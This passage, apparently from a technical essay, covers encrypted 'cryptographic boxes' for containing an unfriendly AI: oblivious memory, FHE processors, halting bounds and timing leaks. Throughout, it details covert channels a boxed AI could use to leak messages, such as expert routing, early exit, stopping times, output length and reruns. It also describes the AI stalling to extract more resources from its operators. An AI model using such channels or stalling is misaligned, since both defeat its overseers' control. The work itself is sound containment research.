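If x is 13, then c = 1, a = 3 and b = 26, so r = 3. If x is 4, then c = 0, a = −6 and b = 8, so r = 8. In both cases the evaluator carries out one comparison, one subtraction, one doubling and one selection, all on ciphertexts. Rewriting the formula as b + c·(a − b) saves a multiplication.

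A circuit that makes such a selection is called a multiplexer. *A new vision for TFHE and compilers*, from Sunscreen, a company that builds FHE tools, proposes using multiplexers for arbitrary computation, together with circuit bootstrapping, which turns an ordinary encrypted bit into a larger ciphertext that can control a multiplexer.

Both sides of a branch must be safe to compute. If a program divides by d only when d isn't zero, the evaluator performs the division anyway. The division circuit must return some value when d is zero, which the selection then discards.

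Nested branches are a bigger problem. Ten levels of two-way branches produce 1,024 paths, and a direct translation into a circuit computes all of them. An interpreter avoids this by encrypting the program counter, which is the position of the next instruction. If instruction 57 is a conditional jump to instruction 200, the interpreter computes

next position = c·200 + (1−c)·58

and fetches whatever is there. It follows one path and applies the same circuit at every step. However, it now has to fetch an instruction from a position that the evaluator can't see.

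### Reading memory without revealing the address

Imagine four memory cells containing 5, 9, 2 and 7. The program wants cell 2, counting from 0. The evaluator compares the encrypted address with 0, 1, 2 and 3, which gives the encrypted indicator bits 0, 0, 1 and 0. It multiplies each cell by its indicator and adds the results:

0·5 + 0·9 + 1·2 + 0·7 = 2.

To write a value v, the evaluator replaces every cell mⱼ with mⱼ + eⱼ·(v − mⱼ), where eⱼ is the cell's indicator. This recomputes all the cells but changes the contents of only one.

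For a larger example, take a 4-megabyte memory of 2²⁰ cells, each 32 bits long, with a 20-bit address. The first address bit and its negation give two indicators, and each further address bit splits every indicator in two, using one AND gate and one exclusive-or (XOR) gate per split. The evaluator then masks each bit of each cell with an AND gate and combines the masked cells bit by bit with XOR gates.

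| Part of the read | AND gates | XOR gates |
|---|---|---|
| Making 2²⁰ indicators from 20 address bits | 1,048,574 | 1,048,574 |
| Masking 32 bits in every cell | 33,554,432 | 0 |
| Adding up the masked cells | 0 | 33,554,400 |
| Total | 34,603,006 | 34,602,974 |

One read therefore takes about 69 million gates. *CryptoEmu* (2021), which describes an emulator that runs processor instructions on encrypted data, reports about 25.6 milliseconds per gate for both kinds on a single processor core. At that speed, one read would take about 20 days. Nearly all of that time goes into bootstrapping, which a graphics processor can now do in less than a millisecond, according to Zama's *Bootstrapping TFHE ciphertexts in less than one millisecond*. At a millisecond per gate, the read would take 19 hours. The work parallelizes well because the longest chain of gates that must run in sequence is only about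 60 long.

*Doubly Efficient Private Information Retrieval and Fully Homomorphic RAM Computation* (Lin, Mook and Wichs, 2022) explains why the evaluator can't skip any cells if it stores the memory in the ordinary way. If it skipped a cell, it would know that the program hadn't asked for that cell, even if the contents were encrypted. If it fetched only the requested cell, Hal could send 20 bits with every read by choosing the address.

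A reader of *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* raised the same problem, asking whether hiding which location the program accesses requires the evaluator to combine every instruction with every memory location, even instructions that don't write. With 500 MB of memory, this would make the program at least 500 million times slower. Christiano agreed that a C program with that much memory would be very slow, and said current methods would be even slower than the reader suspected. At two gates per bit, scanning 500 MB takes 8 billion gates, or about 93 days at a millisecond per gate.

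But Christiano thought the program didn't have to work like a C program. Functional languages such as Lisp, which many AI researchers used, suit the transformation much better. Christiano hoped a large Lisp program might run only ten times slower on twenty times as many processors. This assumed constant-rate homomorphic encryption, in which ciphertexts are larger than their messages by only a fixed factor. No one had invented it yet, but Christiano expected someone eventually would.

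### Oblivious Turing machines

An older way to avoid full scans comes from the theory of Turing machines, which store their data on tapes and move a reading head one cell at a time. The head's movements normally depend on the data. In 1979, Nicholas Pippenger and Michael Fischer showed how to convert any Turing machine into an oblivious one, whose head movements depend only on the step number and the input's length. If the original machine runs for T steps, the oblivious one runs for about T log T.

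The machine keeps the active cell in a fixed place and slides the tape's contents past it. It divides the tape into zones that double in size with distance from the active cell, and rearranges a zone of size 2ⁱ only once every 2ⁱ steps or so, on a fixed timetable. Each zone then takes a roughly constant amount of work per step, and a run of T steps needs about log T zones. An evaluator can follow the same timetable under encryption, using selections to move the contents left, right or not at all. A run of 2³⁰ steps becomes about 30 times longer, ignoring constant factors.

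This adds little computation for programs that already work like Turing machines, but most don't. An ordinary computer is a random-access machine (RAM), which can jump straight to any address, while a Turing machine has to move along its tape one cell at a time. According to Lin and colleagues, converting a RAM program into a circuit can increase the computation quadratically, even if the program already reads all its data. The 2³⁰ steps could become about 2⁶⁰.

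The gap is even wider for programs that read only a small part of their data. A binary search finds an entry in a sorted list of 2²⁰ items with about 20 reads, but a circuit for the same search has to process every item.

### Oblivious RAM and the missing key

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) hides the addresses that a program uses by constantly moving its data. In the version that Oded Goldreich and Rafail Ostrovsky published in 1996, a client with a short secret key stores encrypted data on a server, in levels that double in size. To read an item, the client uses the key to choose a few places to look at every level, then puts the item back in the smallest level. On a fixed schedule, it merges the smaller levels into larger ones and reshuffles them. The server sees a fixed number of reads at random-looking places.

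This takes far less computation than a scan. Lin and colleagues report that newer versions need only about log N operations per access for N items, which is the best possible. For 2²⁰ cells, log N is 20.

However, an evaluator has no secret key. It could run the ORAM client under encryption, but the client would then produce encrypted addresses, and the evaluator needs plaintext addresses to fetch anything. The key holder would have to decrypt the addresses for every access. Revealing them could be harmless if the public interpreter generated them honestly, using random numbers that Hal couldn't see. But the box would depend on a machine with the secret key continually answering requests from the machine that runs Hal.

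*Fully Homomorphic Encryption for RAMs* (Hamlin, Holmgren and colleagues, 2019) identifies a further difficulty, that an evaluator can go back to an earlier state. ORAM is safe because the data moves after each access. Suppose an evaluator saves a copy of the memory, lets a program read one item, then restores the copy and runs a second program that reads an item. If both runs access the same locations, the evaluator can infer that both programs probably read the same item. A client that keeps its own state can refuse to go back, but nothing prevents the evaluator from copying ciphertexts.

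### Homomorphic encryption for RAM programs

Hamlin and colleagues introduced RAM-FHE, in which anyone can run a RAM program on encrypted data in time close to the program's worst-case running time. Their construction used an idealized form of program obfuscation, and nobody could prove it secure under a concrete assumption. Lin and colleagues replaced the obfuscation with a construction that relies on ring-LWE, a form of LWE that uses polynomials, and on circular security, which ordinary FHE of unlimited depth also assumes.

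Lin and colleagues begin by writing the memory as a polynomial. The formula that ran all sixteen logic gates is a small example, because its value for the inputs x and y is the table entry stored at the address (x, y). The polynomial for a larger memory has more variables, one for each digit of the address. They use an encryption scheme that lets an evaluator put the encrypted digits directly into this polynomial and get an encryption of the contents of the cell at that address.

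Evaluating the polynomial directly saves no work, because it has as many terms as the memory has cells. The evaluator therefore prepares lookup tables before the run. Modulo a small prime, each variable has only a few possible values, so a table can list the polynomial's value for every combination. When an encrypted address arrives, the evaluator reduces it modulo many small primes, looks up one entry in each table, and combines the results. Together they determine the polynomial's value, just as 52 is the only number below 105 that leaves remainders 1, 2 and 3 when divided by 3, 5 and 7.

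The reduction still covers the evaluator's lookups, although their locations now vary with the ciphertext and so may seem to violate obliviousness. These locations depend on the encrypted address only through its ciphertext, which looks random and which the attacker in the security game also has.

A boxed program also has to write to memory. Lin and colleagues use a structure from ORAM in which memory is divided into levels, each twice the size of the one before. New values go into a small buffer, and the evaluator sorts and merges the levels under encryption on a fixed schedule. A read returns a ciphertext inside another ciphertext, and the evaluator uses the encrypted secret key to remove one layer. In a box, the public RAM program would be the interpreter, and Hal would be its encrypted input.

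The whole run takes about T¹⁺ᵋ steps times a power of the logarithm of the data size. The designer can make ε as small as desired, but a smaller ε means a higher power of the logarithm, which can make the run much slower. For a memory of 2³⁰ cells, the eighth power of the logarithm is 30⁸, or about 660 billion, which is roughly 600 times the number of cells.

In *Towards Practical Doubly-Efficient Private Information Retrieval*, Okada, Player and colleagues implemented the memory-reading part. They estimated that a naive version for about 2²⁰ entries would store at least 10⁷⁸ elements. Their optimizations brought this below 5.3 × 10¹¹, but answering one query still took 2.5 × 10¹² lookups, more than two million per database entry. For databases of about 2¹³ entries, the program ran within minutes on ordinary hardware.

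Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Making Doubly-Efficient PIR Practical* that, for a database of 2²³ entries, the best earlier construction needed 733 terabytes of storage and over 2³⁷ reads. Theirs needs 171 gigabytes and 2²⁴ reads, and it retrieves a batch of 5,461 entries in 112 seconds, or about 21 milliseconds per entry.

The 21 milliseconds would be misleading for a boxed program, though. A program that uses the result of one read to choose its next address can't put both reads in the same batch, so it would wait up to 112 seconds for each. Only a program with thousands of independent reads at once would get the full benefit. And 2²⁴ reads is twice the number of entries, so a batch still involves more memory accesses than one scan of the database. The measurements are also for a fixed, unencrypted database, and a boxed program would need the extra machinery for encrypted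 contents and writes.

### Encrypted processors

Engineers have nonetheless built processors that run encrypted programs, mostly by keeping the memory small and scanning all of it at every access. An early design, FURISC, had only one instruction, which subtracted two numbers and jumped if the result was negative. *Virtual Secure Platform* (Matsuoka, Banno and colleagues, 2020) describes a more conventional processor with many instructions, along with a compiler for C programs. The client encrypts the compiled program and its inputs, and the server evaluates the processor's circuit gate by gate, once per clock cycle.

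The processor handles instructions in five overlapping stages, so the server can evaluate more gates at once. Its memory is a tree of multiplexers. The last address bit selects one cell from each neighboring pair, the next bit does the same with the remaining cells, and so on until one is left. A memory of 2²⁰ cells would need 1,048,575 selections, but the processor would have to prepare only 20 encrypted bits to control them. TFHE can make these selections without bootstrapping after each one, because the noise grows only gradually from level to level.

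Matsuoka and colleagues got the time per clock cycle below one second, which they estimate is nearly 1,600 times faster than FURISC. At one second per cycle, the encrypted processor would need about 32 years to run the billion cycles that an ordinary one-gigahertz chip completes in a second. Christiano had guessed in the comments that each processor operation would take about 300 homomorphic operations, and that programs would, optimistically, run "only a couple billion times slower".

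The prototype's parameters give an estimated 80 bits of security. That is too little for a dangerous program, since a machine performing 10¹⁸ operations per second completes 2⁸⁰ in two weeks.

More recent projects have made the individual operations faster. *Towards a Functionally Complete and Parameterizable TFHE Processor* (Reyes Häusler, Ott and colleagues, 2025) presents a processor for FPGAs, chips that can be reconfigured after manufacture. The processor carries out instructions on encrypted data entirely on the chip and performs 240% to 480% more bootstrappings per second than the best earlier design.

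The French research institute CEA-List took a software approach in 2025 with MadPanthera, a virtual processor for encrypted 8-bit numbers. It has about fifty instructions and has run array sorting, averaging and a single artificial neuron. According to CEA-List's *Fast fully-homomorphic encryption*, which times whole algorithms instead of clock cycles, MadPanthera is on average almost twice as efficient as earlier work. Encrypting only the data wouldn't be enough for a box, because the sequence of instructions would still be visible. To hide the instructions too, an evaluator would have to compute the result of every instruction at each step and select one.

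Phantom, a virtual machine that implements the standard RISC-V instruction set, encrypts both the program and its input. Programmers can write for it in Rust. In ENS Public Goods Working Group's *Funding Phantom Zone*, its developers list "input dependent execution" among its features and say that nested branches don't increase computation exponentially. The encrypted program counter can take a different path for each input, and the developers say that the server learns nothing about the program or the input from the execution trace. They also advertise arbitrary running times, but somebody still has to decide when the server should stop.

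If bootstrapping were sped up to one millisecond and nothing ran in parallel, a processor operation would take roughly 0.3 seconds by Christiano's guess of 300 operations, plus the time for memory access. With CryptoEmu's gate times, it would take nearly 8 seconds.

### Neural networks

The reader who asked about 500 MB of memory also pointed out that a simulated neural network would suit the box perfectly. If the connections are public, the evaluator only has to combine each neuron with the neurons connected to it. It would have to do this even if the weights were public, so hiding them adds no operations.

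A dense layer multiplies a list of inputs by a table of weights and uses every weight every time. With 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, it performs 16,777,216 multiplications whatever the input is. Between layers, the network applies a simple function to each number, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. This is a branch, but the evaluator can handle it with a selection or with the lookup table used in bootstrapping. Choosing the most likely next word takes a fixed series of comparisons, and looking up that word's list of numbers for the next step takes a scan. These exceptions make a dense network nearly oblivious, rather than completely so, but they are small compared with the rest of the network. (Running a large model under encryption is still extremely slow.)

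Many techniques for reducing computation in modern networks skip operations. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router sends each token (a word or part of one) to a few of many subnetworks called experts. Suppose a layer has 64 experts and uses two per token. If the evaluator can't see which two were chosen, it has to run all 64 and multiply the unwanted results by zero, which is 32 times as much work. If a designer reveals the choice to the evaluator, Hal can send about 11 bits per token from every such layer, because there are 2,016 possible pairs. Hal wouldn't need to control its router deliberately if whoever trained the weights had already arranged for the routing to carry a message.

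Networks with early exit, which stop after a few layers if the answer already seems clear, have a similar problem. If a 32-layer network can stop after any layer, the number of layers it uses leaks up to five bits per token to anyone who can time the computation.

Whether sparsity, which means skipping multiplications by zero, keeps execution oblivious depends on where the zeros come from. If the designer sets certain weights to zero before encryption and publishes their positions, the evaluator skips the same multiplications in every run. The execution is then oblivious, although the pattern reveals part of the program. A hostile author could hide a message in the pattern, but the message couldn't include anything that Hal worked out during the run. If the network computes the zeros from its input, skipping them creates a channel that Hal can use while running.

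### Revealing a branch bit to save time

A designer could also have the key holder decrypt the condition c of a computationally heavy branch, so that the evaluator computes only the side it needs. When both sides take the same amount of computation, this roughly halves the work. But it breaks the security proof, because the attacker in the security game can't decrypt c and so can't simulate what the evaluator does next.

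Revealing which branches a program takes can expose private data even when the program is harmless. A binary search through 2²⁰ sorted items makes about 20 comparisons. If the evaluator learns each result, it learns which half of the list contains the item, then which quarter, and eventually the exact position, which a full scan would have hidden.

Hal can write a hostile program that leaks a message by branching on its first bit, then its second, and so on. If the key holder decrypts at most 100 such bits during a run, their values can carry a message of at most 100 bits. This cap applies Lampson's suggestion to limit a leak that is too hard to close. But 100 bits could hold most of a 128-bit encryption key, and the cap has to cover the whole run because Hal can keep track of where the message stopped and continue from there.

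Branches on public values are harmless. For example, the interpreter can merge memory levels every thousand steps because the step number is the same for all programs.

### Shortcuts for transparent ciphertexts

Software libraries can reintroduce data dependence even when nobody has decided to reveal a bit. In the toy scheme, the vector (0, 0, 0) with the number 16 decrypts to the message 1, because the scaling factor is 16. This pair has the form of a ciphertext but hides nothing, since it doesn't depend on the secret key. Programmers call such ciphertexts trivial or transparent, and libraries use them to feed public constants into encrypted computations.

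A library can save time by treating public constants specially. An AND gate with a public 0 always outputs 0, so the library can return a constant 0 without bootstrapping. In *CryptoEmu*'s measurements, creating a constant takes about 0.004 milliseconds, roughly 6,000 times less than an AND gate.

These shortcuts are safe if the transparent ciphertexts contain only the interpreter's constants, which are the same for every program. They leak if the person preparing the box also uses transparent ciphertexts for parts of the program, perhaps because most of a large memory starts out as zeros. Suppose the evaluator runs 1,000 AND gates on 1,000 bits of the program. This takes 25.6 seconds if all the bits are properly encrypted, but about 15.4 seconds if 400 of them are transparent zeros. The running time reveals the number of zeros, and the ciphertexts reveal where they are.

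Hal couldn't change this pattern during the run. Whether a later ciphertext is transparent depends on the public circuit and on values that were readable from the start. If Hal's encrypted data could affect transparency, an attacker could check for transparent ciphertexts and win the security game. Terrisse's 2023 plan had a flaw of this kind, in a gate that sometimes left its ciphertext unchanged. Processing unchanged ciphertexts faster would have exposed the flaw through timing as well.

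Values that the evaluator holds in plain text need separate care. In ordinary cloud services, a server often multiplies a client's encrypted data by its own unencrypted weights, and if its library skips zero weights, the running time reveals how many there are. Microsoft's SEAL library by default stops with an error, which is also visible from outside, if an operation produces a transparent ciphertext. This can happen when a server multiplies by zero. In a box, the person preparing Hal should encrypt every bit of the program, including the zeros, and the evaluator's library should take shortcuts only for constants in the public interpreter.

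## Running time and halting: fixed bounds on steps, size and output

An evaluator's public schedule has to end, but the evaluator can't tell when a boxed program has finished, because the position of the next instruction is encrypted, like everything else in the program's memory. An ordinary computer stops when its program reaches the last instruction, and anyone watching the machine can see when that happens.

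An evaluator that could tell whether an encrypted program had halted would win the security game, because it could distinguish a program that halts after ten steps from one of the same length that never halts.

The operators also can't always work out the running time beforehand. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever halt. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on the program's own text and then does the opposite of the result. Nor can any procedure give an upper limit on the running time of every halting program, because one could then decide whether any program halts by running it up to its limit.

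The halting problem is solvable in principle for real computers because their memory is finite. A program with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states. If it is still running after that many steps, it has repeated a state and will run forever, but that is too many steps to run in practice.

Many programs, such as neural networks with a fixed layout, have a useful limit. Others have a limit they rarely come near. *How to Run Turing Machines on Encrypted Data* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of the simplex algorithm for linear programming, which is fast on most practical problems but takes exponential time on rare ones. A self-improving AI like Hal has no known limit.

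### Running exactly T steps

The standard solution is to choose a number of steps T in advance and run exactly that many, whatever the program does. A program that finishes early must then keep its answer intact for the rest of the run. The interpreter therefore maintains an encrypted halt flag h, which is 0 while the program is running and 1 once it has finished. At each step it computes

new state = h·(old state) + (1−h)·(next state).

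This is the same selection that replaces a branch. Once h is 1, the state and the flag stay the same, but the ciphertexts keep changing at every step. If they stopped changing when the program halted, an attacker could use this to win the security game.

Take Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It replaces the pair (a, b) with b and the remainder of a divided by b, and repeats this until the second number is 0. Starting from 48 and 18, it gives

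(48, 18) → (18, 12) → (12, 6) → (6, 0).

The answer, 6, is ready after three steps, and a fourth would divide by 0. With the flag set, the pair stays at (6, 0) for the remaining steps. Gabriel Lamé proved in 1844 that the algorithm takes at most five steps per decimal digit of the smaller number, so T = 100 is enough for any two 20-digit numbers.

Fletcher, van Dijk and Devadas (2012), in *Towards an Interpreter for Efficient Encrypted Computation*, get the same effect by ending each program in a block of code that only jumps back to its own beginning. The user sends a server the encrypted data and a number of steps, and the server runs that many steps and returns the encrypted state. The user then decrypts the program counter and checks whether it points to the final block. The server learns the number of steps and the number and sizes of the encrypted inputs. It also knows the program,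 which is public in this design. They argue that an estimate of the running time is the least that such a server can learn. In a box, the estimate does no harm if the operators choose it before the run, because it then can't depend on anything Hal works out.

With a leveled scheme, the key holder has to choose T before generating the keys.

### Decrypting the halt flag

A fixed bound can waste a lot of work. Suppose the bound T is 2⁴⁰ steps, or about 1.1 trillion, and the program finishes after 1.5 million. The evaluator then does about 733,000 times as much work as the program needs. At one second per step, which is roughly the speed of Matsuoka and colleagues' encrypted processor, the program needs about 17 days, but the run takes about 35,000 years. The key holder could avoid this waste by decrypting the halt flag after every step and telling the evaluator to stop as soon as it is 1.

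But then Hal can choose any number m up to 2⁴⁰, wait until step m, and set the flag. Anyone who notices when the machine stops learns m. Fletcher, Ren and colleagues, in *Suppressing the Oblivious RAM Timing Channel*, measure such a leak as the base-2 logarithm of the number of different traces an observer could see. With 2⁴⁰ possible stopping times, the leak is at most 40 bits, enough to spell any eight letters.

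The key holder can reduce the leak by checking less often. If they check only after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2⁴⁰ steps, there are 41 possible stopping times, which can carry about 5.4 bits, enough to encode one letter. The table compares several policies for the program that needs 1.5 million steps.

| When the key holder checks the flag | Possible stopping times | Most that the stopping time can reveal | Steps run | Time at one second per step |
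|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 2⁴⁰ | 40 bits | 1,500,000 | 17 days |
| Every 2³⁰ steps | 1,024 | 10 bits | 1,073,741,824 | 34 years |
| At powers of 2 | 41 | 5.4 bits | 2,097,152 | 24 days |
| At powers of 16 | 11 | 3.5 bits | 16,777,216 | 194 days |
| Never before step 2⁴⁰ | 1 | 0 bits | 1,099,511,627,776 | 35,000 years |

Checking at powers of 2 always less than doubles the work, so it suits programs of unknown length. Checking every 2³⁰ steps is better only for very long programs, where the extra steps are a small part of the total. The figures assume that the operators behave the same way whether Hal finishes on the last step or not at all. If their behavior differs, there is one more possible outcome, but the leak with powers of 2 is still under 6 bits.

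Part of the security proof still holds when programs can stop early. The attacker in the game chooses both programs, so it can run them unencrypted and see when each one stops. If both stop at the same check, the attacker can simulate the evaluator as before, and the emissions don't help an observer tell the programs apart. If they stop at different checks, the proof no longer applies. So the emissions reveal only when the program stops, leaving aside the risks of using the secret key during the run.

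Fletcher, Ren and colleagues accept this leak in their work on secure processors, which are trusted chips that decrypt a user's data internally and compute on it. A processor that leaked nothing would have to run every program for the maximum time, which they set at 2⁶² cycles, or about 150 years at one gigahertz. They therefore consider early stopping a requirement for any practical design. Early stopping leaks at most 62 bits per run, which is small compared with the few kilobytes a typical user wants to hide. But it is a lot for a box, because Hal can choose which 62 bits to send.

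### Letting the evaluator find out when to stop

Goldwasser and colleagues' scheme lets the evaluator discover, without asking the key holder, that a program has finished. The scheme relies on functional encryption, in which the key holder issues a key for a particular function. Anyone with that key can compute the function's value on encrypted data but learns nothing else about the data.

One construction turns a program M into a series of programs M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Mᵢ runs M for 2ⁱ steps and returns either M's answer or a symbol meaning "not finished". The key holder issues a key for each of these programs, up to some maximum running time. The evaluator tries the keys in order and stops at the first one that produces an answer. Within each trial, the evaluator follows the fixed head movements of an oblivious Turing machine.

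Each trial starts from the beginning. A program that needs 1.5 million steps fails the first 20 trials and finishes in the 21st, which allows 2²¹ steps. The 21 trials together take 4,194,302 steps, or 2.8 times what the program needs. The total is always less than about four times the number the program needs, not counting the computation required for the cryptography.

This saves the evaluator from always doing worst-case work. The keys are also short, because their size depends on the length of the program's description rather than on its running time. Preparation for an earlier scheme took as long as the longest possible run, and the scheme worked only for programs that could be written as shallow circuits.

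In exchange, the evaluator learns roughly how long the program took on that input. The paper also gives a version that hides the running time by making the evaluator always take as long as the worst case. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that revealing the running time is harmless for many programs. This is reasonable for a client with an honest program and private data, but Hal could choose its running time to send a message, just as it could if the key holder decrypted the flag at powers of 2.

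They also had to stop the evaluator from choosing which programs to run on the encrypted data. If it could run a program that halts at once when the first bit of the data is 0 and loops for an hour when it is 1, the running time would reveal that bit, and similar programs would reveal the rest. In their variant of homomorphic encryption, the key holder therefore issues a token that ties one program to one input. In a box, the token would tie the interpreter to Hal, and the output would have to remain encrypted, so that only the "finished" signal was readable.

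Besides circular security, which ordinary FHE of unlimited depth also needs, the scheme relies on two much stronger assumptions:

- Extractable witness encryption lets someone lock a message so that anyone with a solution to a given puzzle can open it. "Extractable" means that anybody who can break the lock must also be able to produce a solution. Goldwasser and colleagues proved their version secure only against attackers who use the underlying algebra as a black box.
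- SNARKs are short proofs that someone knows a solution to a problem, such as a record of a long computation. Without them, the scheme still works, but the ciphertexts grow with the running time.

### Bounds on what termination and timing can leak

Tools that check programs for leaks of secret data often ignore whether a program terminates, on the grounds that this can reveal only one bit per run. *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* (Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, 2008) shows that a program that produces output as it runs can leak more. The paper's example program prints 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and enters an endless loop when it reaches the secret number, so the last number printed is the secret. Three established checking tools accepted programs of this kind.

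They also proved that no program that passes such a check can do much better than this slow count. If the secret is a random N-bit number and the attacker sees t outputs, the attacker's chance of guessing it improves by at most t/2ᴺ. In their experiment, a program leaked a 32-bit secret in under six seconds on a 3 GHz machine. They estimated that leaking a 50-bit credit card number would take about 18.5 days and considered leaking a 128-bit key infeasible.

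A key holder who keeps checking the halt flag produces the same kind of output. Each check returns "still running" until Hal halts. Hal controls only when these messages stop, so a trillion checks carry about 40 bits rather than a trillion. This limit could stop Hal from sending out a 128-bit key in one run, but a threat or an instruction could be much shorter.

A program that controls its pace as well as when it halts can leak far more. Fletcher, Ren and colleagues describe one that leaks a secret bit by bit, accessing memory if the bit has one value and waiting if it has the other. They limit the leak to 32 bits by letting the processor choose among four access rates at only 16 points in the run. An evaluator doesn't need this protection, because Hal can't change the pace of the public circuit.

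If a box answers a series of questions, the time each answer takes is another channel. Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, propose putting a mitigator around a system that delays its outputs to limit how much information their timing carries. The mitigator can enforce any chosen limit, but a stricter limit makes the system slower.

*Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems* (Zhang, Askarov and Myers) extends this to systems that respond to requests. The mitigator predicts how long each response will take. It holds early responses until the predicted time, and if a response is late, it switches to a slower schedule, for example by doubling the prediction. An observer learns only which predictions failed, and few can fail because the predicted time soon exceeds the longest possible response time.

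If all requests are of one type, their bound on the leak is

log₂(M+1) × (log₂(T+1) + 1) bits,

where M is the number of requests and T is the longest response time. Suppose Hal answers 1,000 questions and takes up to 2⁴⁰ steps for each. The bound is about 409 bits. That corresponds to around 41 failed predictions, each of which takes about 10 bits to locate among the 1,000 questions. Without a mitigator, the response times could carry 40,000 bits, and rounding each one up separately to a power of 2 would still leave about 5,400.

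Zhang and colleagues tested the method on real web pages by placing a mitigator between the browser and the server. With requests grouped by host and file type, pages took about 30% longer to load, and 100,000 requests could leak at most 850 bits. Treating all requests to the same host alike lowered this limit further but almost tripled the loading time.

Even 409 bits is a lot for a box to leak. A mitigator would also need the key holder to reveal, by decrypting, when each answer was ready. If the operators can run every question for the same number of steps, they need neither the mitigator nor these decryptions.

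### Program length, memory and output

The security proof compares programs of equal length, so a program's length must not reveal anything. If a program can have any length up to one terabyte, or about 2⁴³ bits, its length can carry up to 43 bits of information. Hal can't change the length during the run, but whoever wrote the program could have chosen a length that encodes a message. The person preparing the box can prevent this by padding every program to the same size with encrypted zeros. According to *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2024), constant-time programs generally have to either truncate their input or reveal an upper bound on its size.

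Memory also needs a fixed size. Ordinary programs request memory as they need it, and the operating system grants or refuses each request. An evaluator can't see Hal's requests unless the key holder decrypts them, and then Hal can signal by asking for more. The operators should allocate all the memory at the start. If Hal tries to use more, the interpreter can return an error code inside the encryption, where only Hal sees it.

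If the evaluator scans the whole memory at each access, the overheads from spare steps and spare memory multiply. Suppose a program needs 2²⁰ steps and 2¹⁶ memory cells, but the operators set the bounds at 2²⁴ steps and 2²⁰ cells. The run has 16 times as many steps, and each takes about 16 times as long, so the total work is about 256 times what the program needed.

Hal may also be able to choose the length of its output. To avoid transferring a large, mostly empty file, the key holder might first decrypt the length of Hal's answer and then request only that much. If the answer can have any length up to 2²⁰ bits, someone watching the network could get about 20 bits of information from the size of the transfer. The evaluator should instead send a block of fixed size, with the length of the answer encrypted inside it. One reply under *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* describes a similar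 rule for the automatic test of Hal's output, which would receive only a bit string of a length the designers had agreed on beforehand.

If Hal can produce several outputs, the evaluator should send them at times set in advance. Otherwise the timing of each output carries information, much as a stopping time does.

### When the bound is too small

Sometimes T steps won't be enough. Fletcher, van Dijk and Devadas note that a user can't always know how many steps a program needs. If the bound was too small, the user finds out only after decrypting the result. The obvious response is to rerun the program with a larger bound.

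Raising the bound after a failed run looks to an observer just like checking the halt flag at intervals. Suppose the operators first allow 2³⁰ steps and double the bound after every failure, up to 2⁴⁰. The final bound then has 11 possible values and can reveal up to 3.5 bits. The leak is the same whether they start again or continue from the saved ciphertexts. Continuing saves work, but with a leveled scheme they may have to start again under new keys because the old parameters don't allow a deeper computation.

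The leaks also add up over repeated runs. Fletcher, Ren and colleagues warn that if one run can leak L bits, a server that replays a program N times may learn N × L bits. Ten different programs, each with the 11 possible bounds above, could together reveal about 35 bits. To limit the total, operators also have to limit the number of runs, and they should set that limit before they see any results.

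Reruns also give Hal some influence over the operators. One commenter on Christiano's post compared Hal to an inventor ordered by an evil dictator to build a superweapon. The inventor stalls by building impressive prototypes and asking for more resources. Another commenter replied that Hal can't do this because it can't communicate with its jailers. That is correct if T is final. But if the operators give every unfinished program more time, Hal can ask for more time by leaving its halt flag at 0, and they can't tell whether it needs the time or is stalling. Another reader thought producing nothing might be Hal's best strategy, since the operators might then try a similar AI with more resources.

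One way around this is to give Hal a problem where an unfinished answer is still useful. For example, in a search for a shorter delivery route, Hal can keep the best route found so far in its output block. The key holder decrypts the block after T steps and uses whatever route is there, without ever looking at the halt flag.

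## Attacks on the machines that handle the secret key

The US Army's 131-B2 cipher machine, whose emissions exposed its messages in 1943, encrypted them with a one-time pad. According to Cipher Machines and Cryptology, a history website, it combined each five-bit teletype character with five random bits from a one-time paper tape. For the character 10110 and the tape bits 01101, the machine sent 11011, which has a 1 wherever the two differ. An eavesdropper who intercepts 11011 learns nothing about the character, because each of the 32 possible characters would produce 11011 with a different set of tape bits, and all the sets are equally likely.

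But the machine needed the unencrypted character to do this. In homomorphic encryption, machines also handle unencrypted secrets during key generation, encryption and decryption. Published power and radiation attacks target these steps rather than evaluation, which uses only ciphertexts and public keys.

### Attempts to fix the 131-B2

According to *TEMPEST*, a declassified history from the US National Security Agency, when Bell told the Army's Signal Corps about the problem, the officers doubted that anyone could exploit it in the field. Bell's engineers therefore moved into a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet from a Signal Corps cipher center, and recorded its signals for about an hour. Three or four hours later, they had about 75% of the text.

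Bell proposed shielding the machine against radiation, filtering its power and signal lines, and masking its emissions with other signals, then built a version with shielding and filters. To contain the signals, the engineers had to enclose the machine almost completely, which trapped heat and made it hard to maintain and operate. The Signal Corps rejected this version and instead advised commanders to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter. That zone extends only 50 feet from its center, so Bell's engineers could have repeated their demonstration from outside it.

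In 1951 the CIA rediscovered the problem and reported reading plain text about a quarter of a mile down the signal line. Filters reduced the leakage along the lines fairly well, but the machine still radiated. Under a new policy, intelligence sites had to control 200 feet in every direction or run at least ten teletypes at once, so that their signals would be hard to separate. The distance was 200 feet because that was the largest zone most stations could maintain.

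Engineers also modified teletypes so that all the relays operated together and each character produced one spike instead of five. The size of the spike still varied with the character, so analysts could read it quickly. Another design used ten wires to make every character radiate identically, but keeping the wires balanced proved impractical.

### Recovering a message from the encryption errors

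*RevEAL* (2022), by Aydin and colleagues, describes the first side-channel attack on homomorphic encryption. The target was the encryption step in Microsoft's SEAL library, which they ran with BFV, a scheme for exact arithmetic on integers. To encrypt a message m with a public key (p₀, p₁), BFV draws a random value u and two small errors, e₁ and e₂, and computes

c₀ = Δm + p₀u + e₁

c₁ = p₁u + e₂.

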